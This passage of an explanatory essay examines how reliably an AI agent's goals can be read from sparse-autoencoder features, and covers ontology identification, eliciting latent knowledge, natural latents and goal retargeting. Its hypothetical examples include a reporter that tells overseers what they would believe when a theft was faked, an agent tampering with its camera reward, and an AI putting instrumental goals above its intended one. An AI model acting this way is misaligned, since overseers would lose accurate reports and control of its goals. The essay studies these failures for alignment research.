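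Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which had barely any effect. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active less than half as often. The unstable latents also tended to track surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

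An unstable latent that contributes little to reconstruction or to predicting ordinary text could still matter to a goal, particularly if the goal concerns something rare. An investigator who kept only stable latents could therefore miss the concept she was looking for.

Unstable latents rarely recur individually, but together they occupy similar subspaces in every run. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in random directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

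The subspaces in GPT-2 have many more dimensions than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents effectively used 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. The researchers say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

An investigator may be able to estimate which latents are stable without training more SAEs. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements on a single SAE, with a score of 0.869 (guessing gives 0.5). The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded latents recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because an SAE could divide up a crowded region in many ways. Matched latents were active on the same words, so they were not just chance matches with a nearby direction.

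### Does removing a matched latent do the same thing?

Two latents can point in the same direction and still respond to different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing each one. Li used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 latents from each, and matched them with latents in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs.

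Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the network's output, δ. Separately, Li did the same for the matching latent, which gave a change δ′. A pair passes if

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the first.

| Setting | All pairs that pass | Closely matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
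| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 |

The last column includes only pairs with a similarity above 0.7 for both detecting and rebuilding, almost the same standard that Paulo and Belrose used for shared latents. Between 11% and 41% of these pairs still failed. When Li shuffled the matches between latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the passes are not due to chance.

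The standard of 0.7 is easier to meet than it sounds. Let c be the cosine similarity of the two rebuilding directions, ρ the similarity of the latents' strengths across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. At the layer where the SAE reads the activations, the relative error between their contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

For given c and ρ, this error is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². Two latents that are active on exactly the same inputs but have a direction similarity of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51. An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. In Li's tests, checking whether the error was below 0.25 correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of pairs. The error also takes much less computation than the effect on the output, so it would be a sensible check before carrying a reward weight from one SAE to another.

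### A latent with a hole in it

A latent can also be inactive on inputs that fit its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a latent in the language model Gemma 2 that appeared to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words, but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount along that direction. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, the "short" latent no longer helped the model name the first letter.

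Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE could activate both a "short" latent and a general "starts with S" latent for the word. Instead, it includes "starts with S" in the "short" latent and leaves the general one off, so fewer latents are active. Researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned a general latent that was off whenever the specific one was on. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025) adds that absorption is often partial, with the general latent only weakly active.

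Suppose an agent is rewarded for words starting with S. If an investigator describes this reward using only the latent labeled "starts with S", her description gives "short" no reward. If she instead weights every latent by how far it points in the "starts with S" direction, "short" gets about the right value. An absorbed concept is therefore still in the dictionary, but she may miss it if she chooses latents by their labels.

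### Plausible latents from random networks

The usual checks on SAEs do little to show that their latents are the right ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Another language model then described the latents and used the descriptions to predict where they were active. Its predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, particularly when the networks were larger. Many of the random networks' latents probably responded to single words in the input, which remain recognisable after passing through random layers. Latents in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words.

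In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the SAE at or near random values while using a trained language model. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing what the model knows, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72.

In another test, ordinary SAEs captured 71% of the variation in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Yet three of the four types of SAE found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, which is a problem for anyone looking for a goal that depends on a rare one.

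Stability is a better test than description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, but their descriptions could still score well. Similarly, no latent passed Li's removal test when its partner came from an SAE with random directions.

### SAEs built to agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have given up on consistent latents too early. They cite a theorem about dictionaries in which different sparse codes always produce different activations. If two such dictionaries perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data with at most k latents active at a time, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. In a small artificial test with 16 features, a TopK SAE recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97. On a real language model,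 TopK SAEs with different seeds reached an average similarity of 0.80.

Real SAEs don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they never reconstruct activations perfectly. The theorem can also require an enormous amount of data. For a dictionary of m latents, the required number of examples is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16 latents and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. The artificial test succeeded with 50,000, so this requirement is stricter than necessary, but the theorem still gives no guarantee for a dictionary of ordinary size.

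In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) improve consistency between runs by changing how they compute the sparse code. An ordinary SAE computes it in one step, while their method, ConSDL, searches for the best code for each input separately before adjusting the dictionary. Across four small vision and language models, ConSDL's average similarity between runs was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for codes, while six kinds of SAE averaged about 0.71 and 0.57. In artificial data, methods that agreed more between runs also recovered the true features better.

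However, runs can agree because they started from the same directions. Archetypal SAEs, which restrict each direction to the range of the activations, had seemed unusually stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to the starting point their runs shared. On DINOv2, the mismatch between runs was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs and 0.243 for archetypal ones, but only 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the same directions.

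ConSDL's latents also change with the size of the dictionary. A single latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six latents in a larger one, which represented features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. An investigator who gets nearly the same latents from every seed could therefore still have to decide whether to state a goal in terms of retrievers or tails.

### Which rewards any good dictionary can express

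A reward that is linear in a network's activations, r = u·h, splits into latents and a leftover just as a reward model's score did. If h = Df + e, where D holds the SAE's directions, f is the code and e is the error, then apart from a constant

r = u·h = (Dᵀu)·f + u·e

If dictionaries A and B leave reconstruction errors e_A and e_B, their versions of the reward differ only by u·(e_B − e_A). Any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well in the direction of u can therefore express the reward, whatever its latents mean and even if they are random directions. This may partly explain why the reward model SARM still worked fairly well with a random encoder. A dictionary's success in expressing a reward is therefore not evidence that its latents are the network's own units.

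The argument covers only rewards that are linear in the activations, and a latent's strength usually isn't linear in them, because it stays at zero until the input passes a threshold. A reward based on one latent in A may therefore match no weighted sum of latents in B. The argument also assumes that the investigator knows u, but she usually has to infer an agent's weights from its behaviour, and many sets of weights will fit that behaviour.

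Her prior then decides between them, and its effect depends on the dictionary. Suppose she gives each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². Before she sees any behaviour, the covariance between the rewards of situations s and s′ is

Cov[r(s), r(s′)] = σ² f(s)·f(s′)

Evidence about one situation therefore affects her view of another only if the two share active latents. Which situations share latents can differ between two dictionaries, even when both reconstruct the same activations.

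### Two dictionaries and a red gem

Suppose a network represents colour and shape along two perpendicular unit vectors, v_r for red and v_l for line. A red line produces the activations v_r + v_l, a red gem v_r, and a green line v_l, while an empty scene produces zero. Dictionary A has the latents "red" and "line". Dictionary B has "red line", "red non-line" and "non-red line". The agent's true reward is 1 for anything red.

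| Situation | Code in A | Code in B | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Red line | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Red gem | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Green line | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four situations perfectly, but SAE training would favour B because its activity penalty is lower. With directions of length one, the penalty for each situation is 2 in A and √2 (about 1.41) in B. B is the larger SAE with a latent for every coloured shape. Its "red non-line" latent also resembles an absorbed one, because someone who looked only at the images that activate it most might call it "red".

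The investigator has seen how the agent behaves only when there is a red line or nothing at all, and she has correctly worked out that a red line is worth 1. From this she can conclude that w_red + w_line = 1 in A, and that the weight on "red line" is 1 in B, where the other two weights could be anything.

| How she chooses the weights | Value of a red gem in A | Value of a red gem in B |
|---|---|---|
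| Smallest total of absolute weights | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calculated from the true u | 1 | 1 |

With B, she would conclude that the agent wants red lines and predict that it will ignore a red gem. Her reward fits everything she has seen, and no other reward that fits is as sparse, so she has no sign that it might be wrong. With A, the sparsest fits give different predictions about the gem, so she can see that she doesn't know what the agent will do. But she would have to look at all of them, because a program that returns just one might give her "line" with a weight of 1.

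B would be the better dictionary if the agent wanted only red lines, because this goal takes one weight in B and can't be expressed in A. The red gem and the green line would both be worth zero, so both weights in A would have to be zero, which would make the red line worth zero too.

### Could a subspace replace the latents?

The directions in A and B lie in the same plane, so the investigator could put her prior on u within that plane instead of on the weights of the latents. Suppose the parts of u along v_r and v_l have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Once she knows that they add up to 1, each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Her estimate for the red gem is therefore 0.5, with high uncertainty, whichever dictionary she used to find the plane. The estimate still depends on how strongly the network encodes colour compared with shape.

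This makes her conclusion independent of the seed, but she can't describe a reward for red lines alone, because no such reward is linear in the plane. The plane also has no obvious name, so she would still have to choose a direction in it to describe the goal to anyone else. In a real network, she might need evidence about the reward along hundreds of dimensions.

Li's experiments suggest that combining latents from one SAE does not always recover what a single latent in another does. Li used regression to match a weighted sum of all the latents in one SAE to the contribution of a single latent in another. When that latent had no close match, the regression succeeded for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs in each setting. A reward would be easier to carry over because the weighted sum would have to reproduce only a number, whereas Li's had to reproduce a whole vector at every position in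 the image.

### Useful units or true ones

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, without claiming that it lists the features the network truly uses. Song and colleagues object that researchers already assume latents are well defined when they use common techniques such as steering a model with a latent. They argue that researchers should at least require every run to produce the same latents.

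The pragmatic view works well when the investigator can test her choice of dictionary. She can fit a reward in each one and keep the dictionary whose reward best predicts agent choices she has set aside. But if those choices come from the training conditions, A and B will predict them equally well. To tell the dictionaries apart, she needs situations in which colour and shape occur separately. If she is worried about conditions she cannot reproduce, she has to rely on the dictionary to extrapolate correctly, which is the best argument for wanting true units.

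It is less clear what would make a unit true. The later layers of a network apply their own weights to its activations, not a dictionary. If the goal is simply u·h, then u describes it completely. For extrapolation, it is probably most useful to call units true if they match how the network generalises. If training an agent to seek red lines also makes it value red gems, then "red" is a better unit for its goals than "red line". Brown and Young's maze agents seem more like this, since separate weights for colours and shapes predicted most of their preferences between objects. Other networks may be more like B, and the sparsity of an SAE isn't evidence either way. Recurrence in many different networks might be evidence, if some concepts are natural abstractions.

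An investigator who cannot settle this could fit the reward in several dictionaries that vary in size and type as well as seed, and look for situations where their predictions differ. A and B give different predictions for the red gem, so she should offer the agent that gem next. The method will fail if the dictionaries share a bias. If the sparsity penalty leads every run to learn "red line" as a single latent, all the dictionaries will give the gem a value of zero, however many seeds she tries.

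## Stating a goal in another mind's concepts

An investigator can compare several dictionaries to find out that her description of a goal is unreliable, but this won't tell her whether the network's concept has any counterpart among her own. AI safety researchers have mostly encountered this difficulty when trying to state a goal in human concepts for a machine to pursue, since the machine might divide up the world quite differently. A mind's ontology is the kinds of thing its model of the world contains, and ontology identification means finding what a goal stated in one ontology corresponds to in another. Someone reading a trained agent's goal has to translate from the agent's ontology into a human one, and faces most of the same difficulties.

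### Diamonds in a world without carbon atoms

The standard example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment. The programmers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They know about atoms but not what atoms are made of, so they define diamond as carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, but every hypothesis it can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms, in which it can count the diamond.

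The agent then sees experimental evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, and carry on making diamonds. But none of this agent's hypotheses include nuclei, so the simplest explanation it can form is that the universe consists of indivisible atoms and contains an enormous computer, also made of atoms. In this explanation, the computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent will therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do as a result.

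Adding the right physics to its hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose the agent can now consider universes made of quarks, but its utility function finds no carbon atoms in them and gives them all the same value c. If p is the probability that atoms are indivisible after all, the expected utility of an action a is

E[U | a] = p U_atoms(a) + (1 − p) c

When the agent compares two actions, the second term cancels, so even if p is one in a million, that possibility determines every choice. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

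In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this kind of breakdown an "ontological crisis". The agent needs a rule for restating its old goal in its new model, and Arbital calls finding one an open problem. The rule also has to settle cases that the old model could not distinguish. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12, but it has the same six protons and forms the same chemical bonds. Whether it counts as carbon depends on what one wants diamonds for. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees once we know that they have some of the parts that make up human minds. An AI could face the problem well before it discovers any new physics, if it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

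An investigator with an inadequate feature list is in much the same position as the atomic agent. She can describe a goal only with the features she has, even if the result is contrived, as when her best description of the goal of an agent that moves right is the square where it happens to stop. A translation may also be correct for everything in training and still be incomplete. For example, if an agent has only encountered carbon-12, its concept of carbon could be "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons". She can look for the answer in its activations on a carbon-14 atom, but if its response is weak or erratic, there may be no definite answer until further learning produces one.

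### A reporter trained on answers that people can check

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center posed a related problem about a diamond in a guarded vault. An AI operates the vault and predicts what its cameras will show. Its internal model may represent that a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture in front of the camera. The owners want to train a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Christiano and colleagues called the general task eliciting latent knowledge.

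The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the AI's knowledge into an answer, and the other works out what a person watching the cameras would believe.

| What happens | What the AI knows | What a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond present | Diamond present |
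| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| A thief puts a picture in front of the camera | Diamond gone | Diamond present |

The reporters differ only in the third row, where people cannot supply correct labels. Collecting more labels may even make the problem worse. Suppose ten cases of the third kind are labelled "diamond present" in the training data, and each reporter gives its own answer 99% of the time. Each mistaken label then favours the reporter that imitates people by 99 to 1, and together they favour it by about 10²⁰ to 1.

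In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but does not notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

The same thing could happen to an investigator who trains a probe to read goals from activations, using her own conclusions about past agents as labels. The probe might learn to predict what she would conclude from watching the agent, in which case it would score very well in testing but tell her nothing new. Goodfire's probes for false claims, trained on Gemini's labels, could similarly learn to predict which claims Gemini would label as false. Planted objectives avoid this problem because the people who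 planted them know what they are. But a probe that reads planted objectives correctly could still fail on goals that nobody knew how to plant.

### Wanting something that may exist only in one's model

The diamond and the vault both involve a definite thing that the goal is about. *The Pointers Problem* questions whether there always is one. Wentworth models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility depends mainly on latent variables. These are things in the agent's model, such as trees or other people's happiness, that it infers and does not observe directly. (A latent variable belongs to a model of the world and need not be an SAE latent, although an SAE latent might track one.)

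People seem to care about the actual state of the world and not just their own estimate of it. For example, a person wants her friends to be happy as well as to look happy. This is difficult to satisfy because the things people care about are defined in their own models, and some may not exist. If someone sincerely wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an AI with a better model of the world has nothing to attach that wish to. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a given latent variable, and to say what "corresponds" should mean.

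Behaviour gives limited help even if the agent is perfectly rational. Suppose its utility is u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂), and its choices affect only X₁. For two actions a and b,

E[u | a] − E[u | b] = E[u₁(X₁) | a] − E[u₁(X₁) | b]

The second part of the utility cancels, so no choice can reveal it. Wentworth's example is the happiness of people one will never affect. With a trained agent, the more worrying case is a variable that it could not affect in training but can affect later. Two agents with opposite attitudes to X₂ would behave identically until they could affect it.

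The distinction between a thing and an estimate of it also complicates using learned features as a reward basis. A reward w·f(h(s)) scores a situation by how the network represents it. Suppose the maze mouse can press a button that makes its camera show cheese at its feet. If its goal is to have the cheese feature active at its own position, it should press the button. If it instead scores its prediction of what will happen in the maze, it should not press the button, because its current model predicts that the button won't move any cheese. In mazes without the button, an investigator would fit the same weights to both agents.

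A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggests a way for an agent to keep its goal while its model changes. The goal is a reward r on the states of a fixed, coarse model. Every more detailed theory the agent considers must include a map ι from its own states to the coarse ones, so that the reward in the new theory is r(ι(s)). The diamond agent could then adopt a theory of quarks if the theory specified which arrangements of quarks count as carbon. This makes the translation precise, but defining the map still requires deciding whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

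### When a translation must exist

Some concepts may be much easier to translate than others. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as the critique *Abstractions are not Natural* states it, is that a wide variety of minds will arrive at certain compact summaries of the information useful for prediction. "Tree" is a plausible example, because any mind that examines one tree can learn a good deal about others.

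Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent can be sure that another has an equivalent of its concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but use different latent variables to explain them. A latent Λ can have two properties:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent Λ has two properties, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the observations X₁ and X₂ have in common, so once Λ is known, neither gives any further information about the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

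If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, so Alice's latent is independent of itself given Bob's. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Alice's latent has only one value for each value of Bob's.

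The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially accounts for everything it shares with the other. If Alice wants a guarantee that works whatever latent Bob uses, her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Suppose a coin has either a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads, each equally likely, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. Alice's latent is the coin's bias. Given the bias, the batches are independent, and either batch is enough to identify it with a negligible chance of error. Bob has no concept of a biased coin and only records the number of heads in the first batch. That number also satisfies mediation, because knowing the order of the flips would not improve his prediction of the second batch. As the theorem requires, Bob's number determines Alice's latent almost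 perfectly. If he counted more than 500 heads, the coin is almost certainly the one that lands heads 90% of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Once the second batch is known, the uncertainty about whether the first had more heads or more tails averages 0.058 bits, most of it from coins that are close to fair. The approximate theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit when nothing is known. But the majority is not a natural latent, because it does not account for everything the two batches have in common. A first batch with 900 heads and one with 510 have the same majority but lead to very different predictions about the second batch.

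### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. It tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but in a discussion of *Natural Latents* its authors say they have no equivalent result for agents whose predictions only roughly agree. They do have partial ways around this. Many of the agents researchers have examined for goals do not clearly satisfy the condition at all. The maze network, for example, turns an image into a move, and nobody trained it to predict images.

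A natural latent also need not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. Whether they do depends on how the observer divides up the world. Suppose the midpoint between two particles is at −2 or +2, and the second particle is either 1 to the right of the midpoint or 1 to the left, with all four combinations equally likely. The particles are then at 1 and 3, 3 and 1, −3 and −1, or −1 and −3. If X₁ and X₂ are the two positions, each determines the other, and the arrangement of the particles is a natural latent containing two bits of information. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the midpoint and the second particle's offset from it, which describe the same situation, they are independent, so the only natural latent between them is a constant.

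Physical space offers a partial answer. Most influences are local, so dividing a system into regions of nearby points is less arbitrary than most divisions. This works fairly well for a gas, because you can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region, and distant regions are nearly independent once you know the temperature. The equivalent for a list of activations is less clear, because any rotation of the coordinates preserves the information.

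Whether information is useful also depends on scale. The speed of a rotating gear is useful to someone standing next to it but irrelevant to someone in another galaxy. Some earlier results about natural abstractions concerned only information that survives over unlimited distances, and that restriction would exclude most of what people care about. Natural latents handle approximation, which *Natural Latents: The Math* describes as a major piece missing from the previous work, but someone still has to choose the scale.

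Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. Cryptographers use functions that preserve all the information in their input but are practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's concept were the result of applying such a function to Alice's, each would determine the other and they would be equivalent under the theorem, but nobody could practically translate Bob's concept back into Alice's. In a milder case, linear probes for disc colour failed on the Othello network, even though colour was a simple function of what the network stored.

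The most serious limitation for inferring goals is that the theorem applies to only one probability distribution. In a maze image, for example, two patches might in training always be either both on a yellow line or both on a black background. Either patch is then enough to determine "yellow", "bright in the red channel" and "bright in the green channel". If the patches have nothing else in common, all three are natural latents, and the theorem guarantees that each determines the others. But this holds only while every line is yellow, and when a red line appears, the three concepts no longer agree. So even if the conditions for translation hold perfectly in training, an investigator may still be unable to say which object the agent will choose.

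### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell give a separate, informal argument that real minds should use natural latents. Natural latents suit systems with limited capacity for passing on information, which tend to keep the smallest summary that supports their predictions. They also suit systems with unreliable inputs, which tend to track whatever they can recover from several of those inputs.

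They also point to evidence that concepts converge in practice. Children learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed its possible meanings before hearing it. Networks contain many features that people recognise, and engineers can often merge different networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality, which they called the platonic representation hypothesis.

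Other results are less encouraging. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on problems in group theory, a branch of algebra, and found that they learned different representations in different orders, even when the architecture and the order of the data were the same. In more recent work, the Sokoban networks developed the same kinds of channel from different seeds, but the maze agents developed different colour channels. The poor match between SAEs with different seeds is weak evidence about whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts, because each comparison used SAEs applied to the same network.

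The answer also depends on what counts as the same concept. Two networks can be compared by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar. An agent that uses the red channel and one that uses the green channel could both group yellow lines together and separate them from walls. On this test, the two agents would score as very similar if the images contained few other colours.

Even physics may not supply concepts that every observer must share. Temperature is a common example of a natural abstraction, but to derive thermodynamics from the motion of particles, physicists have to choose which fine details to ignore and assume that the universe began in an unusually orderly state. Different observers might ignore different details. This is a good reason to doubt that all learners must converge on the same concepts, but a weaker reason to doubt that people and networks share concepts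 like "tree", since learners with similar surroundings and senses will often benefit from ignoring the same details.

### Shared concepts and different goals

If the natural abstraction hypothesis were true of coins and walls, every CoinRun agent would represent both, and an investigator would recognise both. She would no longer have to worry that the right feature was missing from her list, but she would still have to find out which of the two the agent pursues. She could not infer this from the presence of a coin feature, because Hilton's network had one and still ran past coins.

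Small differences between two versions of a concept matter more for goals than for descriptions. If an agent's concept and an investigator's classify 99.9% of a million possible plans the same way, they differ on a thousand. Someone describing ordinary behaviour would hardly notice the difference. An agent that searches all million plans for the highest score could easily choose one of the thousand, since plans with extreme scores tend to be unusual.

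A goal may also concern something that leaves too few traces to be natural. One participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. Whether a smile is sincere is one example. This may be less of a problem with trained agents, because their rewards had to come from something a program or a person could measure. But as in the vault example, a system can also learn about what lies behind the measurement.

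### Retargeting a search

Wentworth's proposal to "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), would use the agent's own concepts without first translating all of them. It assumes that a network has learned a concept suitable as a target, such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the network contains a general-purpose search, a process that looks for ways to achieve whatever target it receives. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's target.

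The advantage is that researchers would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose the target well. Wentworth expects that they would usually have to write it in the AI's "internal concept-language" because it wouldn't already exist there, and that they would have to repeat the procedure during training. That amounts to using learned features as a reward basis. An investigator could also use the same connection in reverse to read the search's existing target, but would then need to translate it.

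Wentworth does not think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the AI may well have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but these could be very fuzzy. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) treats locating the search's target and finding the right encoding for a new target as separate problems, and focuses on the first.

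There may also be no general-purpose search to retarget. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tested Wentworth's idea in Craftax. Transplanting weights from copies trained on single tasks redirected the agent, and transplanting two sets usually made it pursue both tasks. But each set served only one task, and the experimenter found no common place to set a new target. The agent seemed to have a collection of reflexes that training could strengthen separately.

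Even a network that does search may have adapted its search to one goal. A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, decides which square n to explore next by adding two numbers:

priority(n) = cost so far + estimated cost from n to the target

In a maze, the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the target, ignoring walls. This works for any target, so changing the target changes the estimate automatically. But a network trained on only one goal could have learned a rule of thumb that works only for that goal, such as "squares towards the top right are promising". If researchers changed the target but left this rule in place, the network would keep searching the wrong part of the maze. The search's success can also depend heavily on which plans the network considers.

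A defender can answer that a capable agent must solve many subproblems to reach its goal, so its search has to accept new targets all the time, and researchers would need to change only the outermost target. People do take on unfamiliar tasks this way, though they also often act out of habit. Wentworth adds that if dangerous intelligence requires a retargetable search, a system without one may not be very dangerous. Neither point helps an investigator predict what a network that works mostly by reflex will do next.

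### Attaching value to a learned concept

Byrnes suggests a plan that needs no separate search process in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023). It applies to AI that learns a model of the world and, separately, a value for each thought. As a rough approximation, the value of a thought is a weighted sum of the concepts it contains:

V(thought) = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(thought)

Here cᵢ measures how strongly the thought involves concept i. Byrnes compares the plan to making someone enthusiastic about the moon. If a person you greatly admire says the moon is wonderful, your value for "the moon" may jump. You may then start collecting moon-themed cards or volunteer for a lunar mission, because thoughts of doing so also involve the moon.

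With an AI, researchers would wait until it had learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, find the corresponding activations, and give that concept a very high weight, perhaps setting all other weights to zero. This is a reward basis in the sense used here, except that the researchers choose the weights instead of inferring them.

If a thought's value were just the sum of its concepts' weights, "a villain destroys the moon" would be attractive, because it contains the moon. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this by responding to changes, though he is still unsure of the details. The thought begins with the moon present and ends with it absent, so if the moon has a weight of 1, the value falls from 1 to 0 and the thought feels bad. Whatever the details, an investigator who recorded only which concepts had positive weights would not know what the agent would do about those concepts.

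Byrnes raises most of the objections to the plan and leaves several of them open. Researchers might find the wrong concept. For example, if they look for whatever is active when a character in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of "someone saying 'human flourishing' in a video" instead. Byrnes proposes checking when the candidate activations occur and what they connect to. This is sensible but has the same difficulties as labelling any other learned feature. "I am being helpful" would be even harder to find, because researchers would have to identify a time when the AI was being sincerely helpful, and they could not tell from its actions whether it was sincere.

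Setting every weight except the one for human flourishing to zero might leave the AI incompetent, since it would have no motivation to recharge its batteries unless it worked out each time why that mattered. Byrnes would therefore let useful steps acquire value of their own. But the AI would have no built-in distinction between these steps and its final goal, and might come to pursue them at the expense of human flourishing. Byrnes hopes the steps would keep a lower value because their value derives from that of human flourishing. A high weight for "battery" might therefore reflect either a final goal or a useful habit.

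The plan also has no protection against an ontological crisis. As the AI learns more, or considers plans unlike anything it has met, the associations that make up "human flourishing" may no longer go together. Radical changes to human bodies or minds, for example, might fit some of them and not others. The AI would then have to decide what it cared about, and Byrnes acknowledges that the plan gives people no control over how it does so. An investigator who had correctly read the weights before then would have to examine the agent again, and might find that no single concept had the weight the old one did.
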